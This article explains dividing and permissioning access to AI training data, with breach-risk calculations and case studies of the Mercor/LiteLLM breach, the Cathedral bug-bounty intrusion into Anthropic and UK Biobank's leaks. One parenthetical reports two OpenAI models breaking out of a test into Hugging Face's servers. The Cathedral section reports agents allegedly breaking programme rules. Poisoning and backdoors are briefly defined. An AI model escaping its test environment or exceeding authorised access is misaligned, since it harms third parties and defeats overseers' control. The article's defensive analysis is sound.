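# Dividing and permissioning access to AI training data as a security measure

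## Training data, evaluation data and the case for dividing access

Dividing and permissioning access to AI training data means that an organisation that builds or tests AI systems keeps its data in several separate stores and decides individually on each request to use one. AI developers, data vendors and research bodies all do some version of this. Sooner or later somebody will steal a password or bribe an employee, and dividing access is meant to ensure that this person gets only a small part of the data.

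The idea of dividing access to data is older than modern AI, and armies and the computer scientists of the 1970s worked out most of it. AI complicates it because training turns the data into a new object, the model, which developers then copy, sell and put online.

### Models, training and evaluation

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines them in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as the learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the model influences another. Training sets the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as learning from examples: when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections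 so that it does better.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area using a single parameter, w, so that price = w × area. Currently, w is 2, in thousands of dollars per square metre. The next training example is a flat of 50 square metres that sold for 150 thousand dollars. The model predicts 100 thousand, which is 50 thousand too low. To reduce the error, the training algorithm increases w slightly, to 2.1. This change of +0.1 is a model update, and a different sale would have produced a different update. The same principle applies to large language models, although they have billions of parameters and developers compute each update from a batch of examples or a longer period of training.

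Training data are the text, images, records or human feedback from which a model learns. Evaluation data are the questions, tasks and answers that people use to measure a model, and the model should not have seen them in training. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a developer who trains an image model on some pictures of cats and dogs, then tests it on new pictures to find out whether it has learned what a cat looks like or has only memorised the first set. The two kinds of data differ only in how they are used. Sherman notes that well-known test sets could equally serve as training data, so copying a test set into the training data by mistake turns evaluation data into training data.

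### What the data are worth, and to whom

Personal records are an obvious target for theft. Sherman gives the example of a doctoral student who downloads a health dataset onto a computer that criminals have already infected. The criminals steal the records and sell them, and could also use them to scam the people in the dataset.

Trade secrets are worth stealing because good data are expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, computing power and specialised labour. A competitor who steals a well-prepared dataset avoids part of that cost. Sherman notes that the right dataset, often a proprietary one, is especially valuable in drug discovery. He adds that stolen data can also help an attacker understand how a model behaves and so attack the model itself.

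Some data are dangerous in the wrong hands, regardless of their cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer needs questions about pathogens and laboratory methods, along with the correct answers. A file of these questions and answers might help a novice directly, without a model.

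Ordinary test answers are harmless to read, but they stop being useful once they enter the model's training data, because a model that has memorized them scores well without having the skill. The thief may be the party being tested or a spy. Sherman imagines a foreign intelligence service intercepting a test set that a government agency built to evaluate a private company's model before buying it.

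All these are losses of confidentiality, which means that someone reads data they have no right to read. Integrity is a separate property, which data have if nobody has changed them without authority. An intruder can copy a file without changing it, or alter a file without being able to read it, so protecting one property may not protect the other. Poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something harmful or wrong, is an attack on integrity.

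The attackers differ mainly in the access they start with. An outsider has none and must get it, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password. An insider already has access. In one of Sherman's examples, a company leaves its training data on an internal server without access controls, and employees who don't need the data download them to personal devices. A supplier, such as a labelling firm or a cloud host, holds part of the data or a way into the system, and can do harm deliberately or through poor security. A curious partner follows the agreed procedure in a joint project but tries to learn as much as it can from whatever it legitimately receives. Such partners matter in federated learning, where data holders keep their data and share only model updates.

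An automated agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement, can play any of these roles. An outside attacker can use one to look for ways in. In one competition, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An agent that a company uses internally may hold accounts and permissions much as an employee does. Sherman leaves agents out of his analysis because they are permission-based and semi-autonomous, which would have made it too complex. His framework is simpler as a result, but it omits a user that can go through far more files in an hour than any employee.

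### Compartments and permission

A compartment is a store of data kept separate from other stores by its own access rules. Permissioned access is access that someone grants to a named party, for a stated purpose, after deciding on that specific request. Either can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse and a careful organisation will usually want both.

A hospital group that keeps its X-rays, genetic data and clinical notes on three servers, each with its own list of users, has divided its data into compartments. But if every radiologist is added to the X-ray list automatically on the first day of work, the hospital doesn't have permissioned access, because nobody has judged a request or asked about a purpose. A research archive has permissioned access without compartments if a strict committee reviews each applicant's project and turns many of them down, but gives every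 successful applicant an account that can read the whole database. A thief could get the hospital's X-rays, but no other data, through any of hundreds of radiologists' accounts. The archive gives a thief fewer accounts to target, but each one exposes all of its data.

Military secrecy has long combined dividing information with restricting who may see it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the official definition of compartmentalisation, which is an unranked grouping of information that controls access more finely than levels such as Secret and Top Secret do alone. Two officers with the same clearance can therefore work in different compartments and be unable to read each other's files. Access also requires a need-to-know, which NIST defines as a decision, by someone who holds the information, that a particular recipient requires particular information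 to carry out official duties. Under the executive order that the US Information Security Oversight Office publishes, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the famous early case of dividing access to information. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves limited workers to what they needed to know, and he alone knew about the entire project. The scientists were used to talking freely, and they rebelled. J. Robert Oppenheimer, their director at Los Alamos, insisted that they needed a weekly colloquium to solve the hard problems.

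Computer scientists adopted the rule a generation later. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave military need-to-know as an example. Their main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error.

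Two of their other principles also apply to divided data. Access should require explicit permission, so that a person whom nobody has considered gets none. Designers should also minimize the mechanisms that many users share and depend on, because information could pass between users through each one.

Saltzer and Schroeder also use separate terms for dividing access and permissioning it. "Complete isolation" is their term for compartments between which no information flows. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Complete isolation in this strict sense is of little use to an AI developer, who aims to train a model on the data and release it to other people.

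### What current guidance asks for

The main official text on the subject is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The fifth of its ten practices is to sort data by sensitivity and the protection it requires, then apply encryption and access controls to match. The document adds that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as the input data. Under that rule, a summary of secret documents is also secret, even if it contains none of their secret sentences.

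To support this practice, the agencies recommend "zero trust" systems, which check every request, even those from inside the organisation's network, and secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive data during computation. They want whoever changes a dataset to sign the new version digitally, and they advise organisations to protect data against insiders as well as intruders from the moment the data arrive. They also say that training, development and evaluation sets should not overlap, but the purpose is accurate measurement rather than secrecy. The passage on classification and access control is only a short paragraph, and it leaves each organisation to work out where to divide its data stores and who should decide on access requests.

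Sherman argues that ordinary controls of this sort go quite far in protecting AI data. Hackers may steal the data from a server, employees may leak them by accident, and spies may intercept them between machines, but all valuable data face these risks. Access controls, encryption, monitoring and offline storage address these risks, and he warns against treating AI data as so new that decades of security practice no longer apply.

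Sherman finds at least two risks that such access controls do not cover. One is data that somebody poisoned before the organisation collected it. Access rules can stop tampering with a web dataset after it arrives, but they do not fix anything that was already wrong with it. The other is the neural backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through its training data or design, and that stays dormant until a specific trigger appears. Sherman recommends countering these risks by filtering the data, testing how the model behaves and investigating suppliers.

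Both of those gaps concern integrity. He is fairly content with existing practice on confidentiality, provided that organisations follow it. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners lists model inversion, in which an attacker studies an AI system's outputs to uncover details of its training data. This complicates his view, because the attacker does not need to go through the data store.

### The argument for divided access

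The case for divided, permissioned access has four premises and a conclusion. Suppose a developer keeps its data in ten compartments and has approved an engineer to use one of them to train a speech recogniser. An attacker then takes over the engineer's account.

1. *A breach reaches only what the compromised party could reach.* The attacker gets the engineer's access and nothing beyond it. The exposure, meaning the data an attacker can read after taking over a given account, machine or organisation, is then something the developer fixes in advance when it decides who may read what.
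2. *Compartments fail separately.* The loss of one compartment leaves the other nine closed. There is no common-cause failure, that is, no single event, such as the theft of a shared credential, that opens several at once.
3. *Permission controls what approved people do.* The engineer asked for the recordings in order to train a speech recogniser, and uses them for that and for nothing else.
4. *What leaves a compartment does not reveal its contents.* Statistics, model updates and the finished speech recogniser all go out to people who have no right to hear the recordings, and none of those people can work back from what they receive to what the speakers said.

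Therefore divided, permissioned access limits what a breach exposes.

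## How much a breach exposes when data are divided

An attacker who takes over one account can sometimes reach data that the account has no permission to open. Suppose a company divides its data into ten compartments and gives a speech engineer access to only one. The engineer's laptop holds a saved key to the server where the company builds its software, and that server stores the passwords to all ten compartments because it runs a nightly check on each. An attacker who takes over the engineer's account can use the key to read the passwords and open every compartment.

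The data exposed in a breach include whatever the attacker can reach through stored credentials, which are the saved passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program log in. To measure this exposure, a security team can start with one account and list every machine and data store it can access, then add whatever the credentials saved in those places can access, and repeat until the list stops growing.

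This makes premise 1 less helpful than it looks. If "what the compromised party could reach" covers stored credentials, the premise is true by definition, but the developer's decisions about who may read what no longer fully determine the exposure, because it also depends on every key left in a script. If the phrase covers only official permissions, the developer does control it, but the premise is false.

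Credentials also carry exposure from one organisation to another. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions at Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In one, criminals took customers' account details and stored credentials. If one of those credentials opened a customer's own data store, that store was part of what the breach exposed, however carefully the customer had written its access lists. In the other, the attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and from there they reached datasets. (Criminals are not the only intruders at shared suppliers: two OpenAI models broke out of a test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform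 During Testing* relates.)

### One pool or ten compartments

Premise 2, that compartments fail separately, is a claim about probability. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on it.

Suppose a developer keeps all its data in one pool, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone breaks in and takes all of it. The expected loss, or the average over many such years, is 5% of the data per year.

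Now the developer splits the data into ten equal compartments, each with a 5% chance of being breached, independent of the others. Each compartment holds a tenth of the data, so the expected share lost is 10 × 5% × 1/10, which is 5% again. However, the spread of outcomes is very different. The chance that no compartment is breached during the year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one breach rises to about 40%. The chance of losing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

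That last number is unrealistic because it assumes that no single event can open everything, and the build server in the example above could. A more realistic estimate adds to both designs a common-cause failure with a 2% chance each year, independent of the ordinary breaches. The pool then has a 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 probability of escaping both dangers, so the chance of losing it is 6.9%. Each of the ten compartments faces the same two dangers and has the same chance of loss, so the expected share lost is 6.9% in both designs.

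| Yearly figures | One pool | Ten compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Without the common event: expected share lost | 5% | 5% |
| Without the common event: chance of losing something | 5% | 40% |
| Without the common event: chance of losing everything | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| With the common event: expected share lost | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| With the common event: chance of losing something | 6.9% | 41% |
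| With the common event: chance of losing everything | 6.9% | 2% |

The average loss stays the same because it depends only on how likely each record is to be lost, not on whether records are lost together. Division reduces the risk of losing all the data, but it reduces the average loss only if it also makes each breach less likely.

Dividing the data may well change the chance that each compartment is breached. A compartment with twenty users has fewer accounts to steal than a pool with two hundred, and if this lowers each compartment's own risk from 5% to 3%, the expected loss falls from 6.9% to 4.9%. But ten compartments also need ten sets of rules and ten people to keep them up to date. If a stretched security team lets the risk for each compartment rise to 8%, the expected loss rises to 9.8%, and the developer is worse off on average than with the single pool.

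Dividing the data into three compartments lowers the yearly chance of total loss to 2.0%. Dividing it into a hundred lowers it no further, because the remaining risk comes from a common event that opens every compartment at once. Further splitting makes the usual breach smaller, but only changes to whatever the compartments share will lower the 2% risk. Over ten years, a 2% yearly risk adds up to about 18%.

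### When the share lost is the wrong measure

So far the calculation treats a tenth of the data as a tenth of the damage. Often it isn't.

A developer might have ten compartments, one holding a dangerous file of questions and answers about pathogens and nine holding harmless data. The chance of losing the dangerous file is 6.9% whether the data are pooled or divided, so division alone does not reduce the danger. It does let the developer guard that file more heavily than the rest, which costs less than guarding everything equally well. If the developer cuts that compartment's own risk to 1%, the total risk of losing the file falls to 3.0%. Two of those three percentage points come from the common event, and moving the file onto machines that share no credentials with the rest would remove them.

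Dividing data does harm when losing any one compartment is as bad as losing them all. For example, a data vendor might have a client who will leave after any breach, however small. The chance of losing that client in a year is 6.9% if the data are pooled and 41% if they are divided into ten compartments.

Division helps most when data are valuable only in combination. A hospital might keep patients' names in one store and their diagnoses in another, linked by a code number, so that a thief needs both. If the stores fail independently, the chance of losing both in a year is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Adding the common event raises it to 2.2%, still well below the pool's 6.9%. Because division greatly reduces the risk from ordinary breaches, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the common event, which affects what the compartments share.

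### The Mercor breach of March 2026

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers at the time included the competitors Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor held projects for several of these rivals at once, although a developer that sends a single project to an outside vendor might think of the vendor as a compartment, since it sees only that part of the developer's work.

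The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a free third-party library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), reported in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers published two tampered versions on 24 March 2026, and that these stayed on PyPI, the public store for Python software, for about 40 minutes. The attackers could publish them because they had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions, so the scanner could read those passwords even though it didn't need them. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that the shared environment "increased blast radius".

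The tampered versions collected credentials from the machines they were installed on. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that credentials from more than 2,500 organisations may have been exposed. Nolan compares the attack with a 2023 attack in which a criminal gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations at once, affecting nearly 100 million people.

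This is a common-cause failure that spread from a scanner to a library, then to a vendor and its customers. A developer could have inspected every access list at Mercor without learning that Mercor's security depended on Trivy.

### What Mercor has confirmed and what the extortionists claim

The strongest source is Mercor's own *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors dated 25 June. Mercor stated that the malware let an intruder into "some of our systems" between 24 and 30 March, that the intruder downloaded data, including personal information, and that the company quickly detected and blocked the activity. (The letter describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, which fits Trivy better.) The tampered library was available for 40 minutes, but the intruder had access for up to six days. Stolen credentials would explain the difference, because they keep working after the malware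 is gone until somebody cancels them.

All the information about the size of the theft comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. The usual breakdown is 211 gigabytes of user records, 939 gigabytes of source code and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Nolan reports that the gang published samples, which appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, and that Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

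Sources have repeated these figures without adding evidence for them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four terabytes as Mercor's finding but credits the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. The court filings don't confirm the figures either. Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, says on its page *Mercor Data Breach* that its complaint takes them from public reporting.

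The AI developers worried about whether their own training data and methods had been taken too. Nolan mentions only unconfirmed reports that the breach had compromised customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web, relaying an earlier report in WIRED, wrote that the breach may have exposed how several developers select data, instruct the people who label it and plan their training. Mercor's letter does not settle the question, because it is about the contractors' personal information.

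It is hard to say how well Mercor's internal divisions worked, or whether it had many. If the gang's claim is roughly right, a single intrusion took source code, user records and videos, so any divisions between them failed. Mercor's phrase "some of our systems" suggests that the intruder did not get everything. Both could be true, since four terabytes may be only part of what the company holds.

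### The customers, the courts and the months after

Meta stopped working with Mercor, a pause The Next Web described as indefinite. WIRED broke the news, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause and said the company was investigating, and that Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. The Next Web understood that Google was also assessing the damage, so one tampered library had caused the same problem for at least three competing companies in the same week.

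Contractors sued Mercor over the breach. ComplianceHub, a site for compliance professionals, counted five class actions between 1 and 7 April, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) put the number at seven or more later that month. One plaintiff, Lisa Gill, filed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. She alleges, among other failings, that Mercor did not limit which employees or systems could reach personal information. If so, Mercor kept a pool in the sense used in the calculation above. No court has ruled on this, and Mercor says it strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims in the lawsuits.

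Another suit, brought by Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, points to a less obvious common cause. They are also suing LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a company through which LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates. According to ComplianceHub's summary, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates. If that is true, customers who thought they were checking their suppliers individually were all relying on the same worthless check.

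By July, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to the article's headline, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers. A vendor therefore has little commercial reason to spend heavily on separating its clients' data.

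Dholakia and Jaff planned to divide LiteLLM's build system into separate environments for two kinds of tests, for security scans, and for publishing. They also planned to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. By 30 March, the project had released a clean version from a rebuilt system with isolated environments, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

In October, attackers got malware into LiteLLM again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. The attackers used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The tampered version stayed up for about two hours, and the security firm Wiz estimated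 that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. LiteLLM had separated the steps of its build, but the attack still succeeded because a single credential controlled all its code.

### A wall between rival clients

Banks, law firms and consultancies held the secrets of competing clients long before AI companies did. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* expressed the financial industry's solution as a mathematical rule that a computer could enforce.

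Their rule sorts data on two levels. All the files about one company form that company's dataset, and companies that compete form a conflict-of-interest class. In the example that Sandhu, in *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, uses, banks A and B make up one class, and oil companies X and Y another. A person may open a file if one of two conditions holds:

- they have already opened a file from the same company's dataset, or
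- they have never opened a file from any company in that class.

A new consultant can choose freely between bank A and bank B. Once she has opened a file on bank A, she can never open one on bank B, but she can still choose between X and Y. Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines and so shouldn't advise United, but may advise McDonald's. The consultant's permissions depend on what she has already read, unlike a military officer's clearance, which depends on rank and duties.

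Restricting who can read each dataset does not stop people from copying information between datasets. Suppose Ann works on bank A and oil company X, and Bob works on bank B and oil company X, which the rule allows. If Ann copies a note about bank A into X's files, Bob can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore also barred anyone who can read identifiable information about another company from writing to X's dataset. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, considered this restriction very tight and proposed instead adding new walls as information spreads.

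For Mercor, the rule would have put Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single class. A doctor who had seen Meta's instructions for grading medical answers could not then have worked for OpenAI. Mercor's own project managers would have faced the same restriction, so the company would have needed at least four separate teams. It could not have treated the whole firm as one consultant, because it could then have served only one of the four developers. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, puts its revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, so nearly all of Mercor's business comes from clients with conflicting interests.

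The rule would have had to apply to programs as well as people. It would have treated a backup service that can read every client's files like a consultant who works for all four rivals. Forbidding such access would have been the rule's main contribution to security, because no program with credentials for Meta's data could also have held credentials for OpenAI's. An attacker who used credentials stored in one client's project could not have reached a rival's data.

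Dividing the data might not have contained the March breach. If Mercor had run LiteLLM in four walled-off environments, and all four had installed the tampered version in the same 40 minutes, the attackers would have collected the keys to each one. Brewer and Nash's rule is meant to stop people from learning too much, and it doesn't address identical software on both sides of the wall. A waiting period would have helped more. Dholakia and Jaff plan one for the outside packages that LiteLLM itself uses. A one-day delay before installing any new version would have been longer than both the 40 minutes in March and the two hours in October, but it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless somebody made exceptions.

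Separating Meta's data from OpenAI's would not have protected the contractors either. Their identity documents belong to neither company, so the rule would not require splitting them up.

The rule also has a theoretical weakness. Brewer and Nash put each company in exactly one class, but a firm can compete with two others that don't compete with each other. The chapter *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* credits T. Y. Lin with finding, in 1989, a major flaw in their original proof. This weakness hardly matters for a vendor whose clients all build the same kind of product, but it would matter for one that also served chip makers and cloud companies.

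Mercor's choice of clients has since become a public dispute. The company plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Writing for Scale in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says the company sells no data to Chinese laboratories and has turned down revenue as a result. Scale competes with Mercor, so it benefits from the comparison. Its policy also separates only American developers from Chinese ones, not American rivals that use the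 same vendor.

### The Cathedral intrusion into Anthropic

Seven months after the Mercor breach, another intrusion through a supplier's software, this time at Anthropic, went less far by Anthropic's account. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents found a way in within 12 hours, through business software that Anthropic and other companies buy from outside vendors.

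Cathedral and Anthropic largely agree on the kind of system involved. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT. The details come from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Washington Post's account of Cathedral's draft findings. The researchers saw meeting notes, salaries, job offer details and staff messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached limited parts of those systems, including some business contacts of customers and partners and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

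Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the incident's significance. Cathedral argued in its draft that weak points in ordinary office software can endanger the infrastructure of even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat this as a warning. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. According to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice.

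Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought the problem was real and significant. In his view, connecting outside applications to company systems is difficult for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed it better.

If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders got into the compartment for business records but not the one for models, as premise 2 predicts. This is the clearest difference from what Lapsus$ claims about Mercor. But neither side's published account mentions training data, so the incident offers no direct evidence about that data. Cathedral also says it deliberately held back, so what its researchers opened is only a lower limit on what was exposed.

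The messages are a problem for any scheme that divides data into compartments. Anthropic could keep its weights and code out of the intruders' reach, but its staff had discussed advanced models in a chat system grouped with salaries and sales contacts. Engineers discuss their work wherever it is convenient, and even the most careful division of the data stores does not cover what they write there.

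## Approving access case by case

Separate data stores do not protect data from people the owner has let in. Premise 3 is that these people use the data only for the approved purpose. For example, an engineer given voice recordings to train a speech recogniser uses them only for that. But the owner decides on the request before the engineer has touched the data, so whether the decision limits later use depends on what enforces it.

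### One request from start to finish

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds genetic data, body scans and health records from 500,000 volunteers. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026). In a report published in June, the charity's Oversight Committee described how researchers get access (UK Biobank, 2026). Suppose a cardiologist wants the data to train a model that predicts heart failure.

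Before a hospital researcher can request data, her hospital must be approved. It must show a record of health research and operate from a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. She then describes her study, confirms that it is in the public interest and chooses a tier of data. An outsider would find it easier to steal a password than to set up a convincing research hospital, but a spy who already works at a real hospital can apply as any other researcher would.

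UK Biobank's staff check the background of every researcher who applies and run each name through sanctions software. This stops impostors, but it doesn't ensure that the person using the data a year later is the one who applied.

Reviewers then judge why the applicant wants the data. They can reject a company that admits it wants to price insurance policies, but a dishonest applicant will claim to be planning a worthwhile study.

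The next step is a data use agreement, a contract on what the recipient may do with the data. UK Biobank's version, the Material Transfer Agreement, forbids the hospital to sell the data or pass them on, and requires it to delete them when the project ends. The agreement deters people who could lose their careers by breaking it, but not a thief who takes over the cardiologist's account, because the thief never signed it.

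Each grant of access covers a subset of the data, which limits what a thief can read. UK Biobank originally gave each project only the data its question required, but in 2016 and 2017 it began to allow exploratory projects with broader datasets. Anyone training a model also has a reason to ask for as much data as possible. Access expires, normally after three years, so that forgotten accounts don't stay open for an attacker to use.

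While the cardiologist works, logs record what her account does. The company that runs UK Biobank's computing platform sends alerts about unusual downloads only after they happen. Logs help an investigator trace an insider, but they are less useful against an automated agent that has copied everything before anyone reads the alert.

In an output check, a person or a program inspects each file before it leaves. UK Biobank had no output check, which is the step best placed to stop an insider with a valid account while the theft is happening.

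Finally, the hospital reports every year, and UK Biobank compares the hospital's publications with the approved plan and checks that each author is a registered researcher. It suspends institutions that don't comply. Checking publications can catch a partner who publishes a study outside the approved plan, but not one who sells the data, since the sale wouldn't appear in a paper.

### The Five Safes

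UK Biobank organises these precautions using the Five Safes, a framework that developed from a four-part version from the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. Each heading covers one question about the proposed access.

| Heading | Question | UK Biobank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Vetting of all researchers |
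| Safe data | How much do the data reveal about a person? | Removal of names and other identifying details |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | A contract with strict security requirements |
| Safe outputs | Do the results give away anything confidential? | Review of publications |

A data owner can offset weakness in one area with strength in another. For example, very detailed data may be acceptable in a locked-down setting, and data that reveal little about anybody may need no special setting.

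UK Biobank's controls on settings and outputs were weak. A contract doesn't stop anyone from copying a file, and a publication may appear years after the data have left UK Biobank. Both controls rely on researchers keeping their word, which the vetting is also meant to predict, so one dishonest researcher defeats three of the five safes (people, settings and outputs). In UK Biobank's defence, the software behind today's secure research environments was not available when the biobank opened to researchers in 2012.

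### Three kinds of access

"Approved access" can mean that the cardiologist downloads a copy, works on the owner's computers, or sends in a program and gets back its results.

If she downloads a copy, the data could also leak from her hospital's servers, her laptop or any backup of either. The owner can't see who opens the file, and cancelling her account does not delete it.

In a secure research environment, a researcher logs in to a system that the data owner controls and analyses the data there. She can read individual records but is supposed to take away only results, such as a graph or a table of averages. If a thief steals her credentials, the owner can cancel them to end the thief's access. How much the thief has taken by then depends on how well outputs are checked before they leave the system.

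A user who submits code may never see a record. She writes her program using a description of the data or an invented sample, the owner runs it on the real data, and she receives the output. Lifebit, a company that sells such systems, describes this as submitting code instead of credentials. A thief with her account would have to submit a program too, but a very short one could output the whole table, so this kind of access also depends on checking the output. It is safer mainly because the owner can inspect every program before running it.

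### A click or a committee

On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can require users to log in, share their username and email address with the owner, and accept the owner's conditions before getting access. The owner can approve each user by hand or let the site approve everyone automatically.

Automatic approval isn't permissioned access in the sense used here, because nobody decides on the request. It keeps out programs that copy public web pages indiscriminately and gives the owner a list of email addresses to write to if something goes wrong, but an attacker with a throwaway address can get through in a minute.

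Review by a committee like UK Biobank's is much harder to fool than a simpler check, but much slower. If both lead to a download, the owner has similar control over the file either way, though committee review gives the owner a better idea of whom to sue if the data is misused.

### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data. In 2021 it opened a secure research environment, the Research Analysis Platform, to all of them, largely because whole genome sequences were too big to download. It still let them download most other data until August 2024, when it moved nearly all work to the platform. By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

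Researchers accidentally put some copies on the public internet. Scientific journals commonly ask them to publish their analysis code, and some uploaded participants' data along with it. In March 2026 The Guardian reported that this had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's cooperation, the reporter used the person's birth month and year and the details of a major operation to find their records.

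Sir Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that there had been no hack or data breach, and no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. UK Biobank said it had suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness. Rocher and Morley accused it of playing down the exposure. Their criticism appeared on 14 April, the day an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba.

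UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings. Its staff found more than 160 that mentioned UK Biobank or similar projects. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three offered participants' data. According to DW, a British minister told Parliament that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the listings, although a contractor working for it obtained participants' records from one of them.

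In two of the three cases, the hospital behind the project identified the seller. One was a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital and the other was a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital. Neither had registered with UK Biobank, and both had used a registered colleague's account. In the third case, UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the listing to one hospital's project and the dataset to another's, and has no clear explanation. It also has few ways to check what the hospitals told it.

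Stricter vetting would not have stopped the two sellers whom the hospitals identified, because neither had applied for access. The weak point was the platform's download controls, which blocked UK Biobank's own files but let researchers export files they had made, since they need their results. UK Biobank believes the sellers modified its files and exported them that way.

UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service there, that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until an output check was in place. It was already buying an automated system because it had worked out that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. The rest of the data stayed available without an output check.

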